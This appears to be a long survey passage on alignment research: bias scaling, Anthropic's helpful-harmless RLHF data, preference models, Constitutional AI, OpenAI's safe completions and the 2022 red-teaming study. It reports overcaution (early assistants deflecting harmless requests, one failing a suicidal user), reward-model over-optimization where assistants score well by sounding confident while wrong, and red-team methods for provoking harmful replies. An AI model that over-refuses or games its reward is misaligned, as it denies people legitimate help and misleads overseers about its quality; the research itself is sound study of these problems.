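A year later, Anthropic's researchers did find a harm that rose suddenly with model size. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell et al., 2023) tested whether models trained with RLHF would avoid biased answers if a user asked them to. The researchers used models of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, with varying amounts of RLHF. They asked each question in three ways: on its own, with a request to avoid bias, and with that request plus a chance for the model to write down how it might avoid bias before answering. They never defined bias for the models.

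The main test was the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), which has 58,492 multiple-choice questions covering nine kinds of prejudice. In one question, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book an Uber, and the model is asked which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't include that information, so the correct answer is that it can't be determined. The bias score is 1 if every answer that picks a person fits the stereotype, −1 if every such answer goes against it, and 0 if there is no bias.

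Without the request, the score stayed at or near 0 until models reached 22 billion parameters, then rose abruptly to about 0.20. The 2022 paper lacked this kind of evidence. The model sizes were also fairly close together, at 22, 52 and 175 billion parameters, unlike the fortyfold gap in the Gopher results. Still, only two models were larger than 22 billion, and a score based on multiple-choice answers may make a gradual change look sudden, a concern also raised in the dispute over emergent abilities.

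The same large models could also reduce the bias. In the 175-billion-parameter model, the request alone cut the bias score by about 43%, to roughly 0.11, and the request with written reasoning cut it by 84%, to roughly 0.03. The researchers concluded that "moral self-correction" emerges at 22 billion parameters. They believed that models of this size can follow instructions well enough and understand concepts such as stereotyping.

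BBQ alone is weak evidence for that threshold, because the smaller models had almost no bias to correct. A second test, Winogender, is more informative. The model fills in a missing pronoun in sentences such as one where a nurse tells a patient that "_ shift" is ending. Across 60 occupations, the researchers correlated the probability of a female pronoun with the real share of women. Without a request, the correlation was about 0.6 at every model size, so this form of bias did not grow with scale. The request lowered the correlation only in models with at least 22 billion parameters.

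With written reasoning, the largest model brought the correlation close to 0, mostly by using "their." When the researchers instead asked it to match the employment statistics, the correlation approached 1. They took no position on which result was fairer, saying it depends on context.

In the third test, a law professor asks whether to admit a student to a class. The researchers used the records of real law students and varied only the student's race, "Black" or "white." Models with fewer than 52 billion parameters treated the two about equally, with or without the request. At 52 billion, the model was about 15% less likely to admit Black students without the request and about 5% more likely with it. The researchers reported a gap of only 3% against Black students for the 175-billion-parameter model without the request, which seems inconsistent with their statement that discrimination increased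 with size.

The effect of asking the largest model to be fair also depended on the amount of RLHF. The model disfavored Black students by 15% after 50 training steps, treated the groups equally after about 600, and favored Black students by 10% after 1,000.

Later researchers questioned both the threshold and the explanation. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes the need for 22 billion parameters. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) uses models' behavior and internal workings to argue that they are not sensitive to moral differences and make poor use of outside feedback. If so, a less biased answer after a request is evidence that the request worked, but not that the model understands what is wrong with stereotyping.

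### When larger models do worse

Social bias is one example of inverse scaling, in which performance on a task gets worse as models get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find examples, which drew 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes. None of the winning tasks measured social bias or toxicity. For those, McKenzie and colleagues cited earlier work, including a BIG-Bench study in which larger models were more biased on ambiguous questions and another study in which the largest GPT-3 models were the most toxic. They attributed both results to models imitating undesirable patterns in the training text.

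The results on one winning task resemble the sudden failures Anthropic had warned about more closely than the toxicity results do. The task added the word "not" to ordinary multiple-choice questions. One example asked what a beagle is not a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Small models guessed at random. Beyond a certain amount of training computation, several families of models did worse than chance, apparently because they could answer the original questions but ignored the "not." McKenzie and colleagues pointed out that telling a model to avoid a side effect could therefore make the side effect more likely.

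The failure was absent in small models and appeared in larger ones because they were more capable. However, it was demonstrated only on a quiz. The organizers awarded no first or second prizes, partly because many of the tasks did not show convincingly that failure would have serious real-world consequences.

When Google researchers tried the 11 tasks on PaLM models of up to 540 billion parameters, performance on seven of them began to improve again. On another task, in which the model must ignore instructions hidden in its input, performance first improved with size and then worsened. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that even the direction of a trend in small models may not hold in larger ones. They found reversals especially hard to predict for failures caused by imitation, the category that includes bias and toxicity, because a larger model might either learn when not to copy its training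 text or copy it more faithfully.

### Bias and size in recent models

Companies now give nearly all public chatbots further training after they learn to imitate text, so results from 2022 models without that training may not apply to them. Recent studies disagree about whether bias still grows with model size, and much of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask the question.

In *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025), Zhao, Wang and colleagues compared two kinds of stereotyping in Meta's plain Llama models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. To measure explicit bias, they asked a model whether it agreed with a stereotype. To measure implicit bias, they gave it a mixed list of words, such as names common among Black and white people, and had it match one to "good" and another to "bad." Explicit bias fell with model size, to 3% of trials in the largest model, while implicit bias rose,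 reaching about 72%.

Part of the rise may come from models getting better at following the test's format. A model that picks two of the ten words at random will produce the stereotyped pairing about 28% of the time, while one that always picks a word from each group, but in random order, will do so 50% of the time. A score of 72% is well above both, so following the format better can't explain all of the rise. The Llama models also came from several generations, trained on between 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens, which makes it hard to attribute the trend to size alone.

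The researchers then trained the two smallest Llama 3.2 models on Anthropic's harmlessness data. Explicit bias almost disappeared, but implicit bias barely changed. This suggests that such training teaches a model to reject stereotypes it recognizes without removing the underlying associations. Explicit bias varied among finished assistants. Across the study's six topics, the assistant version of the 405-billion-parameter model averaged 21%, much higher than the base version, while the older 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 assistant scored almost zero.

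In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to explain the conflicting results. They asked models the same questions in two ways, such as whether a school should hire Mary as a math teacher, or which of Mary and James it should hire. Models usually treated groups almost equally when judging people separately, but showed much stronger preferences when they had to choose between people with too little information. Across 19 models, the bias in these forced choices increased with model size.

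Not all of these preferences harm disadvantaged groups. Models tended to favor women in scenarios where the chosen person gains an advantage. When asked who was more likely to have written a toxic sentence, most models nearly always chose the man. The difference between the two ways of asking disappeared when the text contained enough information to answer the question. Adding a neutral option reduced the number of biased choices, but the remaining ones were still heavily skewed.

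Marcuzzi and colleagues also found that asking a model to reason step by step strengthened its bias in forced choices. This seems to contradict the 2023 result, but the instructions differed. In 2023 the researchers asked the model to reason about how to avoid stereotypes. A general instruction to reason may just help the model justify its first preference.

The distinction between separate and forced choices can't explain all the results. In the 2022 reoffending test, models judged defendants one at a time, and the racial gap still grew with size. Those were plain models, so training after the initial stage may account for the difference. In *EsBBQ and CaBBQ*, a 2025 study of Spanish and Catalan versions of BBQ, bias generally rose with size, but more clearly in plain models than in those trained to follow instructions. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language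 Models* (2026) also reports that larger models showed stronger bias toward politicians, countries and companies.

*CoBia* (2025), by contrast, found no clear correlation between bias and model size. It used constructed conversations to draw out hidden bias in five Qwen2.5 models, from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model was the safest, and the researchers could not find an obvious reason.

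There is much less evidence on toxicity in trained assistants. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026), models trained to follow instructions were less toxic than their base versions, but every model still produced toxic text when given a toxic opening. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports that four assistants with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters gave toxic replies to between 34% and 40% of a deliberately difficult set of prompts. The smallest had the lowest rate, but the range of sizes is too narrow to establish a trend. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) found no substantial difference in toxicity between open and proprietary models, which suggests that methods for reducing it are widely available. None of these studies repeats the 2022 experiment on assistants across a wide range of sizes, so it remains unclear whether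 toxicity still rises smoothly with size after modern training.

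## How was the helpful and harmless data collected, and what did training on it do?

The models in the two February experiments had learned only to imitate text. Bai and colleagues collected about 162,000 human choices between pairs of replies for the April paper, to turn such a model into an assistant. Some choices came from workers asking for help, and the rest from workers trying to provoke harmful replies.

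### One conversation

Workers chatted with a model and asked for help with anything that text alone could handle. The model gave two replies to each message, and the worker marked which one was more helpful and honest, and how strongly. The instructions gave the example of someone asking what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. Suppose one reply quoted a price of $317, while the other estimated a few hundred dollars and noted that the model couldn't look up fares. The worker should have chosen the estimate, because the model had no internet access and must have made up the exact price. The chosen reply became part of the conversation, and the worker wrote the next message. A typical conversation included about four such choices.

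In red-team mode the window looked nearly the same, but the instructions were titled "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things," and the worker picked the more harmful reply. The researchers later counted that reply as the worse of the pair. In both modes, they discarded pairs where the worker had only the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally.

Bai and colleagues left "helpful" and "harmful" largely undefined because they hoped that varied data from many people would be as valuable as a smaller set carefully checked by experts. The helpfulness instructions did warn workers not to reward invented websites, made-up statistics or idle chatter, and told them that "lying isn't helpful." Workers still often chose replies with broken web links. The guidance on harm was mostly about how to attack the assistant. One message to regular workers suggested telling the assistant that it had given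 bank-robbing tips the day before, and invited them to treat confident factual errors as harmful.

At one point, only about 20 crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk, a platform that pays per task, had produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers kept the workers whose conversations were most sophisticated and varied, because they expected people who write well to also judge well. They added others from Upwork, where they could pay by the hour.

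### Three batches

The researchers collected the pairs in three batches, each with a better assistant than the one before.

| Batch | What the workers talked to | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A 52-billion-parameter model that imitates the prompted model of 2021 | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model, showing only its best reply out of several, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
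| Online | Models trained with RLHF, replaced about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | None |

The researchers trained the base model to give the same next-token probabilities as a plain model given the 14-conversation prompt, but without needing the prompt itself. For rejection sampling, a preference model trained on the base batch scored the candidate replies, and workers saw only the highest-scoring ones.

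About 95% of the harmlessness pairs came from the base batch. The preference model's training data therefore contained many excellent answers to ordinary questions but few good answers to hostile ones.

### Turning choices into scores

If r is the preference model's score for a reply, the difference between two scores predicts which reply a worker would choose:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

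If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It is 73% if A scores one point higher and 88% if A scores two points higher. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities.

The training penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the worker's choice, as with a language model's loss. The penalty is about 0.13 if the model scored the chosen reply two points above the other and about 2.1 if it scored it two points below, so the largest penalties come when the model strongly favors the reply the worker rejected.

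Bai and colleagues trained preference models in the same seven sizes as Anthropic's 2021 language models. They first trained each model on ranked pairs made from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. Accuracy on helpfulness rose roughly linearly with the logarithms of model size and of the number of pairs. Increasing the number of pairs by a given factor raised accuracy about twice as much as increasing the number of parameters by the same factor.

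The scores predicted fairly well how often workers would choose a reply. When a model trained on helpfulness gave a reply a 73% chance of being chosen, workers chose it about that often. But telling good replies from better ones was harder. The final preference model matched workers' choices on 74% of pairs from the base batch, 70% from the rejection sampling batch and 67% from the online batch.

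### Training against the score

In the last stage, the assistant wrote replies to about 506,000 prompts. Some 137,000 were from the workers' conversations, and a language model wrote the other 369,000 in imitation of them. After each reply, the assistant received a reward:

reward = r − λ × D

Here r is the preference model's score, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the assistant has drifted from its starting point. For each reply the assistant writes, one divides the probability it now gives that reply by the probability it gave at the start, then takes the logarithm. D is the average of these values, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The penalty is meant to stop the assistant from earning high scores at the expense of writing normally.

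The researchers set λ at 0.001 and D usually stayed below 100, so the penalty usually lowered the reward by less than a tenth of a point. They thought it might be unnecessary. They also admitted that they had "no good reason" to use the score itself as the reward, except that earlier researchers had. This choice matters for safety because it rewards an improvement from terrible to bad no more than an equal improvement from good to very good. They suggested that punishing bad replies more heavily might improve the worst ones.

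For much of the training, the gain in score was proportional to the square root of the drift, D. Bai and colleagues' explanation was that a small change δ in the assistant's behavior raises the score in proportion to δ and D in proportion to δ², so doubling the gain quadruples D. They tentatively suggested that, as long as this relation holds, training may mainly lead the model to favor replies it could already write instead of teaching it new skills.

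### When the score stops meaning anything

In one test of a preference model, researchers wrote two answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. In one, the assistant said it didn't know and suggested a web search. The other was fluent and detailed but gave the wrong number of electors. The preference model scored the misleading answer much higher. An assistant trained against such a model can raise its score by sounding well informed even when it is wrong.

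To find out when the assistant starts exploiting quirks of its preference model, a problem called over-optimization, Bai and colleagues split their comparison pairs in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They used one model to train the assistant and the other only to check its replies. The two models' scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the score used in training rose above the independent one, which means that part of the apparent improvement came from over-optimization. Larger preference models were harder to exploit.

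The experiment can miss errors that the two preference models share. Both halves of the data came from the same workers, so if those workers preferred confident answers with invented links, both models would learn to score such answers highly, and their scores would not diverge.

Preference models are least reliable at high scores because the data contains few excellent replies to learn from, so the researchers retrained them about once a week on fresh data. They had workers choose between replies from their best current assistants, added these choices to the old ones, and trained new preference models and assistants. RLHF makes a model's replies more alike, so they kept several versions in use at once to preserve some variety.

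The researchers tested this weekly retraining by training one assistant on 44,000 helpfulness pairs from the base batch and another on the same number drawn equally from all three batches. Workers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture, so the improvement did not come simply from more data. However, the researchers acknowledged that their workers had probably improved over the project, which may explain part of the difference. Retraining also didn't eliminate over-optimization. The preference model still predicted larger gains than workers reported, partly because workers' live conversations differed from the ones used to measure the score.

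Workers preferred the final assistant's replies to those of hired professional writers about 56% of the time. Bai and colleagues cautioned that many of the writers' questions were "softball questions," and that a skilled human assistant would still be much more useful.

### Effects on ability

Bai and colleagues used seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading to check for an "alignment tax," the loss of some abilities that many researchers expected when a model learned to behave well. Small models lost ability, but at 13 and 52 billion parameters the trained assistants did better than plain models when given no worked examples, and about equally well when given some. The exception was TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. RLHF also made small coding models worse at programming and large ones better, even though the workers' conversations contained almost no code.

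These gains probably reflect better instruction-following more than new knowledge, since a prompt with a few example dialogues improved the large coding model slightly more than RLHF did. The losses in small models may have arisen because nearly all the pairs came from 52-billion-parameter models, so the smaller ones had to learn from judgments of text unlike their own. A safety researcher who studied only small models would have concluded that training for good behavior reduces ability.

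On some multiple-choice tests, scores jumped suddenly as models got larger. The researchers attributed this to their question format, which helped large models and hurt small ones, and called the apparent leap "arguably misleading." A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues argued more generally that scoring methods produce such jumps.

### Bias after training

The bias tests gave less encouraging results. In one, the assistant completed sentences such as "The Atheist man was very," and an automatic classifier rated how favorable each completion was. RLHF made the completions more positive for every racial and religious group tested, but the researchers could not tell whether it had reduced the differences between groups. The classifier was also unreliable, giving close to the lowest possible score to a completion that described an atheist as skeptical of dogma and guided by reason.

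Measuring gender bias took some ingenuity. The usual test asks a model to finish a sentence such as "The CEO was a," but the trained assistants were more than ten times less likely than plain models to answer with a gendered word. The researchers therefore reversed the sentence ("For work, the lady is a") and looked at the probability of 76 occupations. For each occupation they calculated

bias = average of log [ P(occupation | female word) / P(occupation | male word) ]

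over 12 pairs of words, such as lady and gentleman. A value of zero means that the gendered word makes no difference on average. They then averaged the sizes of these values, ignoring whether they were positive or negative.

The assistants' associations between gender and work closely followed those of the models they started from, but their bias scores were higher. Bai and colleagues explained this by the way RLHF concentrates probability on a model's most likely answers. Lowering a model's "temperature," a setting that controls how random its choices are, has a similar effect. At a temperature of 0.6, the logarithms used to compute the bias scores grow by a factor of about 1.7, and the starting model's scores were similar to the assistant's. On this account, RLHF added no new prejudice, but users would still see stereotyped answers more often.

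The researchers also tested the models on a simplified version of BBQ, the question set that Anthropic used in its 2023 study of self-correction. None of the models looked biased, including those without the helpful and harmless training, and the researchers suspected that the measure was flawed. They worried more generally that their training had aligned the models only "on the surface."

### Why the assistant refused too much

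The most important problem was that helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. To measure this, Bai and colleagues trained preference models on mixtures ranging from all helpfulness pairs to all harmlessness pairs. Models trained on only one kind scored far below 50%, the accuracy of random guessing, on the other kind. When someone asks how to commit a crime, the reply that best follows the request is usually the more harmful one, so a model that has learned only to reward helpfulness will consistently pick it.

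Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness pairs could do well on both. The researchers suggested that these models in effect distinguish the two kinds of conversation and apply the matching standard. Larger models did this better. When the researchers gave harmlessness pairs ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model and 1.5% for the largest.

The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was worse in the assistants themselves. Early versions responded to almost any sensitive remark with the same exaggerated advice, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed even slight displeasure. They had probably over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness, since their scores on hostile prompts were already near the top of the range in the data, while their scores on ordinary requests still had plenty of room to improve.

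Refusing is easy to learn. A reply like "I can't answer that" gets a high harmlessness score, and a model only has to recognize which requests call for it. Another experiment in the April paper shows how easy this is. The researchers measured how much a model's internal activity for a request differed from its usual activity for ordinary requests. Given one hostile and one ordinary request, the best version rated the hostile one as more unusual about 85% of the time, without having seen any hostile examples. With ten hostile examples, the figure was 94% for the largest model and 86% for one with 13 million parameters. Most of the hostile requests were blatant attacks, though, and innocent questions that sound like attacks are much harder to sort.

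In the attack conversations, workers picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn, so the conversations got worse as they went on. By the third or fourth exchange, both replies were likely to be poor. The preference model could learn from such a pair which reply was less bad, but the pairs almost never included an excellent response. If one reply complied with a harmful request and the other evaded it, the worker picked the compliant one as more harmful, and training then treated the evasive one as good.

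The researchers chose this design because they wanted workers to push the models as far as possible, which suited the separate study of attacks. But the same data was used to teach good behavior, and the design was wrong for that. They had also tried asking workers to provoke harm while choosing the least harmful reply, but some workers found this confusing and made mistakes.

The final assistant still had the problem in a milder form. The researchers generated 17 replies to each prompt and printed the one that ranked in the middle, so the samples should be fairly typical. When a user asked how to save a relationship with a husband who hit her, the assistant urged her to leave and told her to contact a shelter or the police. But when a user asked what to do if they didn't want to live anymore, it replied that it didn't understand the question, which is neither offensive nor dangerous but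 gives no help to someone who may urgently need it.

Bai and colleagues proposed a better kind of harmless assistant, which they called a "hostage negotiator." It would stay in the conversation, explain what was wrong with a harmful request, and perhaps try to talk the user out of it. They planned to train it by having workers choose the best available reply to hostile messages, which would give the preference model the examples of good replies it had lacked. In the meantime, they partly fixed the imbalance by using a larger share of ordinary requests in the RLHF stage.

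### Constitutional AI

Eight months later, Anthropic tried a different solution. Instead of collecting better human judgments of harm, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, removed those judgments from training altogether. A language model judged harm instead, guided by 16 short written principles. One of them asks which reply "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say." The method had six steps:

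1. An assistant trained only to be helpful answered a red-team prompt, often harmfully.
2. The same assistant wrote a critique of its answer, based on a randomly chosen principle.
3. It rewrote the answer in light of the critique. The researchers repeated these two steps to get four revisions per prompt.
4. They fine-tuned a plain language model on the revised answers, along with helpful answers to ordinary requests.
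5. The fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each red-team prompt, and another model estimated how likely each was to be the better one under a principle.
6. These estimates, combined with human choices about helpfulness, trained a preference model, and RLHF-style training followed as before.

In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model then critiques its own answer, noting that this would invade the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal, and writes a revised answer that advises against it for those reasons. No worker had to write or choose the revision.

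The method still depended on the earlier work. It used 182,831 red-team prompts. Human attackers in Anthropic's red-team research wrote 42,496 of them, and a language model wrote the rest by imitating human examples. Training no longer needed human judgments of harm, but it still used the human attacks and human judgments of helpfulness.

Workers judged the resulting assistants less harmful than RLHF assistants of similar helpfulness, and Bai and colleagues described the new assistants as "virtually never evasive." However, the comparison somewhat favored the new assistants, as the researchers acknowledged. They told workers in these tests to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, but the workers whose judgments trained the RLHF assistants had no such instruction. The test workers therefore marked down the RLHF assistants for behavior that their training had rewarded. On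 a separate automatic measure of harm, which covered 64 red-team prompts, both types became less harmful as training went on. The strongest evidence for the new method is thus that it reduced evasion without making the assistant more harmful.

Over-optimization also returned in a new form. Assistants trained for too long scolded users or ended their replies with phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for." One added a similar reassurance after explaining to a user why white people are not superior to other races. The researchers reduced this by rewriting some principles to discourage accusatory replies and by varying the principle from one comparison to the next. Keeping the judging model's uncertainty in the labels also helped. When that model wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities came out close to 0% or 100%, and the assistants became more extreme. Limiting the probabilities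 to between 40% and 60% worked best.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models revised their answers nearly as well without them. Adding more principles did not improve harmlessness scores, although the researchers believed it made the revisions more varied. They chose the 16 principles ad hoc and thought a wider group of people should write future ones.

### From refusals to safe completions

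Researchers later called the assistant's fault "over-refusal", which is when a model refuses or deflects harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. They also built tests for it, including a method that automatically generates harmless prompts that look harmful, so every refusal counts as an error.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) argued in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that the underlying mistake was to train models to judge the request instead of the reply. They gave OpenAI's o3 model two prompts that asked for the same electrical details for igniting a fireworks compound from a distance. The model fully answered the prompt that sounded like an engineering exercise, but refused outright when the prompt began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen." A model trained to refuse can therefore turn away honest users because of poor phrasing, while helping dangerous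 users who phrase their requests well.

Their alternative, which they used in GPT-5, gives each reply two scores between 0 and 1, for helpfulness (h) and safety (s), and multiplies them:

reward = h × s

Suppose a user asks about a dangerous topic. Full instructions might have h = 1 but s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might have s = 1 but h = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might have s = 1 and h = 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. Multiplying the two scores removes the incentive to give bare refusals, which had spoiled Anthropic's early assistants. For them, a bare refusal was close to the best possible response to an attack. Helpfulness here includes offering safer alternatives and giving reasons for a refusal, which is much of what the hostage negotiator was supposed to do.

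Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise similar models, one trained with refusals and the other with safe completions, on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe completions made the model safer on ambiguous requests and about equally safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. Among safe replies, helpfulness rose slightly for harmless and ambiguous requests, and by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious ones. The scale gives a bare refusal 1 point and general safety advice 2, so a model can gain a point on malicious requests by explaining its refusals, without helping with the requested task.

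An AI model did most of the grading, but people reached similar conclusions. In a separate comparison on 2,000 prompts, reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's safety rules judged 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time, with the rest tied. Comparing the finished products, GPT-5 and o3, gives weaker evidence because they differ in many other ways. On prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

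Safe completions also carry a risk, because a model that always tries to offer something may offer too much. In the controlled comparison, safety fell slightly on malicious requests for help with illegal acts, though Yuan and colleagues thought most of the additional failures were minor. *ALTSTEER* (2026) more cautiously preserves the model's refusals and steers only the rest of the reply toward explanations and constructive alternatives.

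Anthropic still relies on written guidance, and in January 2026 it published a new constitution for its Claude models. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was moving away from training on a simple list of principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the aim as a model that is "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world." Amanda Askell, one of its two lead authors, was also first author of the 2021 paper that defined an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless.

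Anthropic uses Claude's constitution directly in training, both to create artificial training text and to rank replies, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). The 2022 work was also based on ranking replies, but workers then applied their own ideas of harm, while the standard is now a long public document. The constitution also keeps some hard constraints, including a ban on helping with biological weapons, so refusal is still the intended behavior on a few subjects.

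## How was the red-team experiment run, and what did it find?

Anthropic also used the hostile conversations behind its harmlessness data to compare how well different models resisted attack. Between November 2021 and June 2022, Ganguli and colleagues had 324 crowdworkers in the United States attack twelve models of different sizes and kinds. The August paper's best-known finding is that larger RLHF models are harder to attack than smaller ones, but this is based on only one of the study's two main measures.

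### The setup

Workers read a warning about the content and then instructions to "make the AI behave badly." The researchers suggested a few topics but let workers choose their own. They asked only for creativity, no obvious profanity and one topic per conversation. The worker wrote a short description of the planned attack before talking to the model for about four exchanges. At each turn, the model gave two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one, which gave the worker two chances per turn to get a harmful reply. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 ("Not successful") to 4 ("Very successful"). Each task consisted of five conversations.

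The researchers assigned models at random and didn't tell workers which one they were attacking. The table shows the number of attempts on each.

| Model type | How it produced replies | 2.7B | 13B | 52B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Language model with one example conversation, so that it would answer as an assistant | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 |
| Prompted | The same model with the 14 example conversations of 2021 | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 |
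| Rejection sampling | Prompted model wrote 16 replies, and a preference model chose the two least harmful | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 |
| RLHF | Prompted model trained further to earn high scores from a preference model | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 |

Rejection sampling needs no further training of the assistant, but the assistant has to write 16 replies for every two it shows. Training with RLHF takes a lot of compute, after which each reply takes no more than usual. For both methods, the researchers paired each assistant with a preference model of the same size.

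Random assignment could not make the comparison between models perfectly even. The rejection sampling and RLHF models depended on data from attacks on the largest prompted model, so they can't have existed when the study began. The workers who attacked them may therefore have had more practice.

### Two measures of success

The first measure was the worker's own rating. Ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, with more at 0 than at 4. Workers reported success in about 35% of attempts.

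The second was the harmlessness score, which a preference model gave to each of the assistant's replies in light of everything earlier in the conversation. A lower score means a more harmful reply. Despite the name, the preference model had learned from judgments of helpfulness as well as harm. For a conversation with n replies, the researchers kept only the worst score:

conversation score = min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

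If four replies score 1.2, 0.4, −2.1 and 0.9, their average is an unremarkable 0.1, even though the third reply might contain exactly what the attacker wanted. The minimum, −2.1, reflects that failure. Ganguli and colleagues also tried the average and found it made little difference to their results. However, the minimum tends to fall as a conversation gets longer, because each additional reply is another chance for a low score.

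Conversations that workers rated as successful attacks usually had low harmlessness scores, but the scores varied widely among attacks with the same rating. The researchers therefore reported both measures.

### The workers and their protection

Of the 324 workers, 307 came from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork. The Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour, so they could earn at least California's minimum wage of $15. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. Of the 115 workers who answered a survey about themselves, roughly four-fifths were white, about two-thirds had a college degree, and none was under 25. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks.

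Because the work could expose people to disturbing text, the researchers interviewed professionals who deal with harmful content at technology companies. Following that advice, the researchers told workers in advance what content they were likely to see, let them avoid any topic they found upsetting, and encouraged breaks. They took more precautions for a second job, which involved reading and labeling 1,000 attacks written by other people. They gave this job only to Upwork workers, who could message the research staff in a chat channel and could preview a conversation and skip it.

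The researchers also surveyed the reviewers about their feelings and received 49 responses from a group of 15. On a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"), the average was 0.31 for "upset," 0.24 for "afraid" and 1.73 for "attentive." One reviewer called the tasks "so fun." These results are encouraging, but they come from a small group with unusually good support. The survey was optional, and the researchers sent it through the same chat channel they used to supervise the work. The survey did not cover the attackers on Mechanical Turk. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that attackers enjoyed the task too, but published no comparable figures for them.

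The professionals had also recommended paying for time instead of output, since quotas add to the stress. The researchers paid the reviewers this way, but paid Mechanical Turk attackers by the set. That may also have lowered the quality of the data, because some workers reused one sentence with a few words changed to finish more tasks.

### Results for each type of model

The two measures agree about the differences between types of model but not about the effect of size.

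| Comparison | Workers' ratings | Harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| Small and large models | No clear trend | Improved with size for RLHF only |
| Plain and prompted models | No discernible difference | Little difference, though the plain model did better at 52B |
| Rejection sampling and the rest | Hardest to attack | Hardest to attack, but level with RLHF at 52B |

The prompt had reduced toxicity in the 2021 test, but it did little against live attackers. One reason may be that none of its 14 conversations shows the assistant refusing a harmful request.

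Models that used rejection sampling were hard to attack at every size, even the smallest. However, the researchers thought these models often stayed harmless by being evasive, a fault Anthropic had also found in its early RLHF assistants. Neither of the study's measures included ordinary requests, so a model that deflected everything could have scored very well.

Test designers now try to close this loophole. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of related harmless requests it answers. Refusing harmful requests counts for more because the index covers only severe harms.

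RLHF and rejection sampling improved the average score, but both types of model still produced many conversations with very low scores. In one published example, an RLHF model went along with a harmful request for several turns, making up some of the information it gave, before it refused.

### Did RLHF models really get harder to attack?

The trend with size in the RLHF models is open to the objection that the researchers judged them by the same kind of score that the models' training was meant to raise. The researchers acknowledged in a footnote that they expected these models to do well on this measure "by design."

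The overlap could even create a trend with assistant size. The smallest assistant learned from a small preference model and the largest from a large one. If one large preference model scored all the conversations, the largest assistant was judged by the same measure it had trained on, while the others had trained on rougher versions of it. According to the April paper, small preference models are also easier to exploit, so a small assistant may have learned tricks that a better preference model would not reward.

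The rejection sampling results count somewhat against this explanation. Those models also chose replies by preference score, with the same pairing of sizes, and showed no trend, so selecting for the score doesn't automatically make larger models look better. But the smallest rejection sampling model already did so well that larger ones had less room to improve.

The workers' ratings are a better check, because nobody had trained the models on them. They show no clear trend with model size, even for RLHF. Size may still have made a difference, since the ratings are noisy and people who later read the same conversations often disagreed with them. But a preference model scored the worst replies of larger RLHF assistants as less harmful, while the workers attacking those assistants did not report clearly less success, so the evidence that size helped is weaker than the paper's abstract implies.

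Differences among the workers are a less serious problem. Some were much better than others at provoking harm, and they might have happened to face different models. To check, Ganguli and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each measure:

result = worker + harmfulness of the plan + platform + model type and size + error

The first term gives each worker a separate baseline, so a few skilled attackers can't distort the comparison. The second uses the preference model's score for the plan the worker wrote beforehand. The main results held. This check accounts for who attacked which model, but not for workers' growing experience or the overlap between training and measurement.

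### Which harms did the workers find?

For the labeled sample, the researchers drew 500 attacks on the largest prompted model and 500 on the largest RLHF model. Three reviewers read each conversation and could give it up to two of 20 tags. The five most common were:

- discrimination and injustice
- hate speech and offensive language
- violence and incitement
- nonviolent unethical behavior, such as lying and cheating
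- bullying and harassment

Among these, attacks involving nonviolent unethical behavior succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. Self-harm, child abuse, terrorism and animal abuse were among the rarer subjects. The tag "Other" was also common, which suggests that the list of 20 harms left out much of what people tried.

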